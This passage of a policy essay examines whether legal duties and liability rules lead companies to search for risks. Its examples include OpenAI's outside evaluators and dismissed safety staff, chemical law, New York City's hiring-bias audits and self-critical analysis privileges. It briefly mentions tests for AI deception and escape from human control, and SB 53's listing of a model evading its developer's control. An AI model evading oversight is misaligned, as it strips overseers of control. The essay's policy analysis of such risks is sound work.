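Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. The provision most relevant to strategic ignorance, though, prevents Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. Apollo may have no way to establish this independently, and OpenAI's formal confirmation would be excellent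 evidence for a plaintiff, so OpenAI's lawyers would have a good reason to refuse. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined, and investigators would at least know where to ask questions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is essential that it has this right to explain the limits of its work.

None of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to find out whether ChatGPT makes people lonely or gives them bad medical advice. Transluce comes closest with its work on manipulation, but it reviews OpenAI's tests of models rather than what happens to users. Evaluators may be a useful check on how well a company studies the risks it has chosen, but they can't do much about other risks unless their agreements let them choose what to examine.

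### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry. The two sides disagree about what happened.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

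Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while conducting it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

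Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the company's evidence. The dispute is about what staff could tell outsiders during the investigation. In neither account did OpenAI prevent a safety study, and it had invited METR to investigate and published its own findings. The people who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict its access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, though with less access than Altman had promised.

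The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid talking to evaluators about anything sensitive. Evaluators would then hear fewer informal warnings, and those they did hear would be hard to publish under terms like Apollo's.

### Liability, competition or cost?

Developers search hardest for dangers in the models themselves, such as hacking ability, deception and attempts to escape human control. They can test for these on their own computers, often in hours, and they employ many people to do so. They publish much less about how products affect people after months of use, or about the effects of products that other businesses build on their models. Strauss and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations covered users of its own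 app but not its business customers' users.

Liability could explain part of this division, as in Wagner's theory about immediate and delayed poisons. A model that breaks into another company's systems will probably leave traces, but a lonely user may never connect their loneliness with the chatbot.

Competition explains more of what developers have done than liability does. It explains their interest in accuracy, which customers will pay for, and Anthropic's redactions, which the company attributed to competition. It would also explain why a company might be slow to investigate flattery that keeps users coming back. If liability were the only influence, we would not expect companies to publish test results that could hurt them in court, or OpenAI to estimate how many of its users talk about suicide when a family was already suing it.

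Cost is a less convincing explanation for the largest developers. A company that can search 481 million transcripts for signs of hacking can afford to follow a thousand users for a month. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, because the company would often replace the model before a long study of users was finished.

Liability probably affects what developers record and let outsiders see more than which tests they run. The published evidence can't settle this because it leaves out studies that staff proposed but managers rejected. Florida's lawsuit might reveal some of them. If OpenAI rejected studies of users because of legal advice, but approved expensive tests of the same model's hacking skills, it would struggle to blame the rejections on competition or cost.

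## Do legal duties to look for risks work?

Instead of relying on liability, a legislature can order companies to look for risks. This legal duty, called an affirmative identification duty, applies whether or not a company already suspects a risk. Most safety statutes require a company only to report or act on dangers it has learned of. Chemical law is a good place to compare the two approaches, because regulators in the United States and Europe have used both for long enough to produce figures.

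### Chemicals

Since 1977, Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, has required companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. It doesn't require them to run tests, and each test they do run might give them something to report.

Companies that did have information often failed to report it. In 1991 the EPA offered fixed penalties to companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should have submitted earlier. More than 100 companies joined and sent in more than 10,000 reports. That figure probably overstates the number of violations, because the EPA capped penalties at $1 million per company. It charged $15,000 for a study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other, so a company that had submitted about 167 animal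 studies could add doubtful ones for free.

Some findings stayed unreported despite the amnesty. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, in the blood of a pregnant worker's baby, but it didn't tell the EPA. In 2005 it agreed to pay a $10.25 million civil penalty to settle this and related claims. This was the largest penalty the EPA had obtained in an administrative case at the time, but DuPont's annual sales were more than $25 billion.

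Section 4 of the same law lets the EPA order companies to run tests. Until 2016, the agency had to issue a formal rule for each chemical. It first had to show that existing data were inadequate, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was made in large quantities with substantial exposure. The agency could hardly show a risk without the data that the tests would provide. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 (about 0.3%) of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the agency's reviews began in 1979.

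Congress amended the law in 2016 so that the EPA could often order tests without first finding a risk. But the agency still has to justify each order. In 2024 a federal appeals court set aside an order to study how one industrial chemical affects birds' reproduction, because the EPA had relied partly on evidence that wasn't in the public record.

The European Union reversed the burden with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year can't sell it without registering it and providing data on its hazards. The regulation calls this principle "no data, no market." Larger quantities require longer tests, generally a 28-day study of repeated doses at 10 tonnes and a 90-day study at 100 tonnes. These tests address the shortage of long-exposure tests that Roe and colleagues found in America.

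By the last registration deadline, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. But a German government review published that year found that about a third of the registrations for the highest-volume chemicals lacked required information on at least one point. Companies can fill some gaps using data on a similar chemical, but they didn't always justify the comparison.

The European Chemicals Agency was slow to find these gaps because it checks that a company's file is complete, but not that the science is adequate, before issuing a registration number. It originally had to examine the content of only 5% of files, and the EU raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. A company can usually keep selling the chemical while it supplies the missing data. In practice, the rule has mostly required companies to submit a complete file, rather than adequate data, before they can sell a chemical.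 Even so, it has produced far more information than four decades of American testing orders, mainly because a company that does nothing cannot sell its chemical.

### What a reasonable investigation would have shown

American consumer product law takes a middle course. A company has to report a hazardous defect only once it has information about it, but under 16 CFR 1115.11 the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats the company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to find out whether complaints were true. That includes what a reasonably prompt investigation would have shown. This is constructive knowledge, applied to a duty to report to a regulator rather than to a victim's lawsuit. Another part of the rules normally gives the company ten working days to investigate.

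Suppose a heater company receives three complaints of scorched carpets and doesn't investigate. If a week's work would have revealed a faulty switch, the commission can treat the company as having known about the switch since about when that work would have ended. The longer the company goes without investigating, the more likely it is to be penalized for reporting late.

The rule is much weaker if nobody has complained, because it requires the company to follow up on information it receives. Customers don't complain about harms they don't notice or don't connect with the product. If a chatbot made its users lonelier, the harm would probably go unreported for one of these reasons.

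Nobody knows how many companies comply, because unreported hazards may never become public. The known violations tend to involve companies that had plenty of warning. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay just over $19 million, partly for reporting too late that its treadmill could pull people underneath it. By the time it disclosed the hazard, it had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under, including one of a child who died.

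In 2008, Congress imposed a true duty to identify risks on manufacturers of children's products. Before sale, they must have their products tested for lead and other listed hazards by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. This leaves them little room for ignorance about lead, but it doesn't require them to look for hazards that aren't on the list.

### What AI developers must look for

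The main AI laws mix these approaches. They differ in what a developer must search for and in whether anyone else checks the search.

| Rule | What the developer must look for | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Foreseeable risks of "high-risk" systems to health, safety and fundamental rights | Usually the developer; an outside body for some products | December 2027 or August 2028 |
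| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer describes | State attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | State officials | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | State officials and independent auditors | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

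**Article 9** covers AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures it has set in advance. It must repeat the process throughout the system's life and account for what it learns after release.

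However, the article covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. This excludes harms that the developer can't fix, which are the ones that most discourage it from looking. A developer often has to find a risk before it can tell whether a fix exists, so the exclusion may affect what it writes down more than what it tests.

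These duties were due to start in August 2026, but days before they did, the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

**Article 55** is already in force. It applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations could do so. Developers must assess systemic risks and evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

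In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, must always examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also use research, past incidents and information about similar models to list other possible risks, and decide which ones are systemic. For each systemic risk, they write scenarios and then test the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal behavior nobody predicted. Independent evaluators must normally take part, but a developer can go without them if it can't find qualified ones or its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

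The code mentions public mental health among the subjects to consider when drawing up the list, so our chatbot developer would at least have to ask whether its product makes people lonely. But if it decided that the effect was too small or too limited to count as systemic, it wouldn't have to run the trial.

California's SB 53 requires even less of that developer. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take the most computing power to train. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the law lists, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't prescribe any tests, so a developer whose framework demands little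 can comply with a cursory search. The developer must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any.

The state laws also contain duties that depend on what a developer knows. In California a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and in New York within 72 hours. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

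Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors who only check whether a developer followed its own framework would catch broken promises but miss any important risk the framework omits.

SB 243, a narrower California law on companion chatbots, comes closer to our developer's problem. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts among users and, from July 2027, to report how often they referred users to crisis services. This is a duty to learn about a product's users, but it covers suicide and not loneliness.

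### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of making companies test AI for a specific harm. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer that uses software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. Enforcement began in July 2023.

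The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city doesn't forbid low ratios, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. But a rejected applicant or a federal agency could then use that result against the employer.

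Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. City rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that described the score as its main consideration would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no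 audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such software, or has decided that its software doesn't count. When they wrote to employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

This discretion was partly the result of lobbying. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said software vendors and large employers had pushed for a narrower definition. Paul White, an auditor, told Fleischer-Black in *NYC AI Audit Law* that several of his clients had put audits aside after the final rules of April 2023 changed the definition. Those employers had been willing to do the audits until they thought the law didn't require them.

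#### Did lawyers advise against audits?

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have told employers that ignoring the law was safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. A rough calculation makes this plausible. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one violation could reach $547,500 in a year. Suppose that posting a bad audit raised an employer's chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, for an average cost of $50,000. Not posting the audit would cost less on average unless the employer had more than about a 9% chance of paying the full fine. At first the city received no complaints and took no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

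The direct evidence is thinner. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law, then declined to post the audits. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the software. Lawyers told Fleischer-Black what employers were arguing, including that "publishing" an audit meant showing it only to applicants. One lawyer warned that litigators could exploit published results. None of the lawyers said they had advised a client not to audit.

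DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises employers to get a compliant audit, and suggests that outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of any existing one. An employer that follows this legal advice does look for bias, but it may be able to keep the lawyers' assessment from a rejected applicant.

Most of this evidence is about hiding results rather than avoiding them. The clients who shelved audits when the definition changed are the clearer cases of avoidance, but they may have wanted to save money as much as to avoid a damaging number.

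Other employers avoided the audit by giving up the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in the city, and a lawyer gave Columbia News Service similar accounts. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

#### What the audits could find

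For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, in reports from 31 organizations. Some of these audits could hardly have detected bias. In at least one, the auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores treat every group about equally, so the result gives no information about the software.

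Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and auditors left them out. Suppose that in the example above, the software had also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate from 40% to 33%, and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that the missing applicants were distributed in the worst possible way. When they assumed that missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

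Combining data can also hide bias. Suppose an employer has two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. For one job the software selects 60 men and 30 women, and for the other 30 men and 60 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1.0 because the software selects 90 men and 90 women overall. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant disparities for individual positions that disappeared in combined figures, and notes that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between position-level and combined figures. An auditor can even combine data from several employers that use the same software.

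Auditors had a lot of freedom in other ways too. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring decision, or what evidence to collect. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick data that gave "stellar results," but said they would never do so.

Still, many employers published numbers that a plaintiff might want. In the early reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, which made them suspect that employers were withholding bad audits. But in the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, and small groups produce extreme ones by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't show that most of the software was biased.

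Some employers also learned from the audits. One auditor described clients who first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Another had clients who believed they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on race or sex.

#### The official audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. It called the enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells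 these bias audits, so it has an interest in stronger enforcement.)

The department examined the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Researchers had already listed all 32 as having published audits, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and overlooking those that had posted nothing. This gave employers another reason not to post an audit.

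The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that violations were widespread. Applicants can rarely complain about software they don't know about, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

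Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies in November to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff, under a commissioner who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission.

### Do companies just search badly?

The main objection to identification duties is that a company that doesn't want to find anything will conduct a search that finds nothing. The random scores in New York are an extreme example, and before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear operators overlooked uncomfortable facts while formally complying with the rules. A shallow search may even be worse than none, because the company can show it to a jury as proof of reasonable care.

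In the earlier example of a developer that is liable only for known, unfixed hazards, a proper test and any necessary fix cost the developer 3 on average. Suppose a shallow test costs 0.1 and detects the hazard only one time in ten. It rarely leads to a fix, so the test and any fix together cost 0.3 on average. If the law punishes only developers that run no test, the developer will choose the shallow one. Society then gains 0.5, a tenth of what it would have gained from the proper test.

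**Prescribed methods** make shallow tests easier to recognize. A chemical company required to run a 90-day study must give reasons if it submits a 28-day study as equivalent. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar approach in aviation, where standards require developers to document software throughout its life so that regulators can trace and audit it. But companies can design products to pass a known test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test and pollute less during it, and independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

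It is also hard to prescribe a test for a hazard nobody has identified. The EU code's open-ended testing is meant to address this, as is Rane's proposal for independent tests that reflect a model's real uses. But neither gives a regulator a simple way to prove that a developer did too little. Fixed testing methods probably work better for familiar AI harms, such as hiring bias, than for new ones.

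**Auditors** can judge whether a company's search was serious if they don't depend on that company. In New York, employers choose and pay their auditors, some of whom also sell them advice. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied several hundred factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Chimney pollution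 is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's dangers. Still, if Illinois developers pick and pay their own auditors, the state can expect some of the problems Gujarat had before the experiment.

An auditor also needs access to the data. In New York the duty falls on employers, but the software and much of the data belong to vendors. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that uncooperative vendors were among the biggest obstacles. A legal duty on AI developers avoids this problem because they hold their own models and logs. Unlike voluntary access, such a duty also doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

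**Penalties** have to exceed what a company saves by searching badly. In the example, the shallow test saves the developer 2.7. If that means $2.7 million, the $1 million maximum fine that California and New York can impose for a first violation wouldn't be enough, even if the state caught every shallow test. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so a 0.9% chance of paying it would offset the saving. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026. Under REACH, a company that submits nothing can't sell, but that penalty works only against companies that don't search at all.

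**Whistleblowers** can reveal that staff proposed a better test and a manager refused it, which an auditor usually can't learn from a finished report. Their testimony could settle whether the company's ignorance was strategic. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than the auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often receive a share of the money it recovers. But such frauds may also be easier for staff to notice, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

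The AI laws protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

SB 53 would do little to help a researcher whose managers had refused to run a trial on loneliness, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover loneliness. California also protects employees more generally when they report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. But if no law requires the company to run the trial, the researcher may have no violation to report.

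## Should a company's own safety studies be kept out of court?

Legislators could also encourage companies to investigate by stopping plaintiffs from using what the companies find. Unlike attorney-client privilege, a self-critical analysis privilege would let a company withhold a candid review of its own failings even if no lawyer was involved. A federal judge first recognized one in 1970, but most federal courts have since declined to. Congress and state legislatures have written narrower versions for hospitals, polluters and lenders.

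### From a hospital to a cruise ship

The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a decision of the federal district court in Washington. The plaintiff in a malpractice suit wanted the minutes of any staff meetings about Frank Bredice's death in 1966. The hospital held such meetings because its accreditor recommended them. The court refused the request because it thought doctors wouldn't criticize a colleague's work if their remarks could be used in a malpractice suit. It predicted that the meetings would stop if the minutes had to be disclosed. A plaintiff could still overcome the privilege by showing exceptional necessity.

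Most states now protect this kind of medical review by statute. Companies in other industries had less success when they claimed the same protection, most famously in the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on deck, and he blamed an oil leak. The company gave him heavily redacted excerpts from the minutes of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest, claiming a privilege for self-critical analysis. The captain and the chief mate also relied on the privilege to avoid saying who had known about the leak. Dowling lost at trial, but the appeals court ordered the company to hand over the minutes and gave him a new trial.

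Other courts had generally set three conditions for the privilege, and the Ninth Circuit added the last one in this list:

- The information comes from the company's critical analysis of itself.
- The public has a strong interest in the free flow of that kind of information.
- Companies would produce less of it if plaintiffs could obtain it.
- The company expected the document to stay confidential and has kept it confidential.

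The chatbot developer's loneliness trial would probably meet the first two conditions, and it would meet the last if the developer never published it. The dispute is over whether fear of lawsuits would stop the developer from running the trial.

The Ninth Circuit thought that companies would rarely give up routine safety reviews just because they might be used in court. Companies conduct them to prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow, and to protect their reputations. Carmakers kept testing their cars even after Ford's documents led to huge punitive damages in the Pinto case. The court also doubted that such reviews were usually secret, since there is little point in finding hazards on a ship and telling nobody. Plaintiffs badly needed the records to show whether a company knew of a hazard, thought it dangerous and sent anyone to repair it.

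This is convincing for a leaking fitting, which the crew can see and a mechanic can fix. I find it less convincing for a study whose results the company may be unable to act on fully. The court considered whether companies would conduct safety reviews at all, but fear of lawsuits is more likely to affect studies beyond the routine ones. A carmaker could continue its crash tests but drop one worrying line of research.

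The court treated investigations after an accident differently because it thought a duty to disclose was more likely to discourage them. Moller (2015), a maritime lawyer, doubts that companies would stop investigating, and writes that no capable attorney would advise a client against looking into an accident or near miss. The breach investigations that produced no written reports suggest a more realistic danger, that companies will investigate but leave their own staff less to learn from.

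Federal judges can create new privileges case by case, but in 1990 the Supreme Court refused to protect universities' confidential tenure reviews and said it was "disinclined" to use this power expansively. A self-evaluative privilege would keep relevant evidence from juries, and its benefit rests on a guess about how companies would behave without it. The Fifth Circuit declined to recognize the privilege in 2000, and the Ninth Circuit still hasn't adopted it. Lindsay and Solbakken, in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, defend it but admit that it has had a "badgered existence" in their own federal circuit.

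A few trial judges still apply this protection. Sills Cummis (2007) describes a New Jersey case in which a magistrate judge protected a consultant's report on how a drug company could comply with marketing rules. But occasional wins do little to encourage research, because a company must decide whether to run a study before it knows which judge will hear the case.

### Three privileges written by legislators

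When legislators create a privilege, they can attach conditions that judges would find hard to invent. The table compares the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a typical state privilege for environmental audits, and the federal privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination.

| | Patient safety | Environmental audits | Lending self-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Analyses and reports that a hospital prepares for an outside safety organization and sends to it | Reports of voluntary audits of compliance with environmental law | Results and analysis of voluntary tests of compliance with fair-lending law, if the tests create new data |
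| What plaintiffs can still get | Medical records, and information the hospital keeps separately | Data the company must collect or report by law, and regulators' own observations | Loan files and anything derived from them, and whether, when and how the lender ran a test |
| What ends the protection | Very little, mainly the consent of every provider identified, or a judge's finding that the material is needed evidence of a crime | Waiver, fraudulent use of the privilege, or failure to correct violations promptly | Failure to correct a likely violation, voluntary disclosure, use of the results as a defense, or missing records of the test |

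The patient-safety law gives the strongest protection. The outside organizations pool reports from many hospitals so hospitals can learn from each other's mistakes. A hospital keeps the privilege even if it ignores what it learns, and a plaintiff can't overcome it by showing a pressing need, as one could under *Bredice*.

With protection this firm, hospitals are tempted to put ordinary records into the protected system. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the federal law to withhold medical error reports that state law required. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a safety organization, and that 80% of those thought its feedback had helped prevent repeat incidents. The second figure reflects the hospitals' own opinions, and neither figure shows how much hospitals would have shared without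 the privilege.

Oregon created the first **environmental audit privilege** in 1993, and more than twenty states adopted similar ones. The EPA objected that the privileges would help polluters hide evidence, and it could threaten to withdraw a state's authority to run federal programs. In 1997, Texas narrowed its law to exclude criminal cases from the privilege. State privileges also offer limited protection in federal court, because judges there apply federal privilege rules to claims under federal law.

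**The lending privilege** dates from 1996, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) set out the first detailed rules, and the housing department wrote similar ones for the Fair Housing Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is now responsible for the lending rule, *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*.

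Under this rule, a lender can withhold its test results from regulators and from applicants who sue. It can tell a court that it ran a test and keep the privilege, as long as it doesn't reveal the results. If a court finds that the lender broke the law, or the lender admits it, the other side can use the results, but only for determining the penalty or remedy.

The lending privilege covers only voluntary tests. The Ninth Circuit had suggested the reverse in *Dowling*, saying it might be unfair to use a company's self-criticism against it if the government had required the company to write it. That argument is about fairness. If the goal is to encourage research, the privilege should protect voluntary studies, because those are the ones a company can choose not to run.

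### Why the lending rule suits algorithms badly

A lender's test is privileged only if it creates information that the lender doesn't already have and can't derive from loan or application files. In the usual example, the lender sends two fictitious applicants with the same finances but different races to its branches to see whether loan officers treat them differently.

This works for loan officers, but an algorithm may never see an applicant's race. It would then give the same score to two invented applicants who differ only in race, and the test would find nothing. The algorithm may still disadvantage Black applicants because it relies on something associated with race, such as where people live. Suppose it approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The lender could discover this gap by analyzing past applications, but the CFPB's official commentary expressly excludes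 statistical analysis of existing loan files from the privilege.

A lender might have a stronger case for keeping a study out of court if it surveyed its applicants about their race and compared the answers with its decisions. The answers would be new information, although plaintiffs could still obtain the decisions. The lender could also invent thousands of applicants who resemble real ones, but if it modeled them on its loan files, a plaintiff could argue that the results came from those files.

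A similar rule for AI developers would treat OpenAI's two studies of emotional dependence differently. The trial created new data, so it could have qualified for protection if OpenAI had kept the results private. The analysis of ChatGPT interactions would not have qualified because it used existing records, and neither would Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins. This limit rightly stops companies from hiding ordinary business records by analyzing them, but it also withholds protection from the searches most likely to reveal harm to real users.

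Lenders test their algorithms anyway. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Those who worked at lenders covered by the law all described a unit responsible for compliance, and nearly all thought regulators expected them to test their models. Lenders did this work mainly because federal examiners regularly inspect them without waiting for a complaint. Their testing methods varied widely, and the interviews can't show how many tests lenders avoided. Lenders may also use attorney-client privilege to keep some of the work confidential. Even so, regular inspections seem to have led lenders to do a great deal of testing that the self-test privilege doesn't cover.

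### What changed in 2026

The CFPB kept the privilege when it revised its lending rules in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. Winthrop's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that the CFPB made one small change to the privilege by deleting a phrase that expressly covered suits by people whom a lender had discouraged from applying. The deletion makes it less clear whether a lender can withhold test results from them.

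In a larger change, the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability, which applies when a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. The privilege covers only tests of compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's rules. If the Act and the rules permit unintentional disparities, a plaintiff could argue that a study looking for them isn't a test of compliance and so isn't privileged.

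Such a study could still hurt the lender. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that some state laws still allow disparate-impact claims, and that the federal privilege doesn't apply in a suit brought only under state law. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that New Jersey recently adopted a rule allowing these claims, and that a mortgage industry group has asked a federal court to block it. Mortgage lenders can also still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but they can use that law's own self-test privilege.

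The courts may overturn the CFPB's change. The parties in one challenge will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes another challenge, filed in October. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Winthrop warns banks that a future administration could take a different view and examine what they did in the meantime. A lender that looks for disparities now may therefore create evidence for a later regulator, and it faces little risk from current regulators if it doesn't look.

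Two of the plaintiffs in the earlier challenge, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis and bias-detection services to lenders, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They presumably expect lenders to buy less testing once disparate-impact liability is gone. If they are right, that liability was encouraging lenders to look for bias, even though the results could be used against them.

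### Did audit privileges lead to more audits?

State environmental laws should offer a useful test, since some states adopted an audit privilege and others didn't. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of manufacturing plants in both kinds of state. It found that the laws had no apparent effect on whether plants carried out audits.

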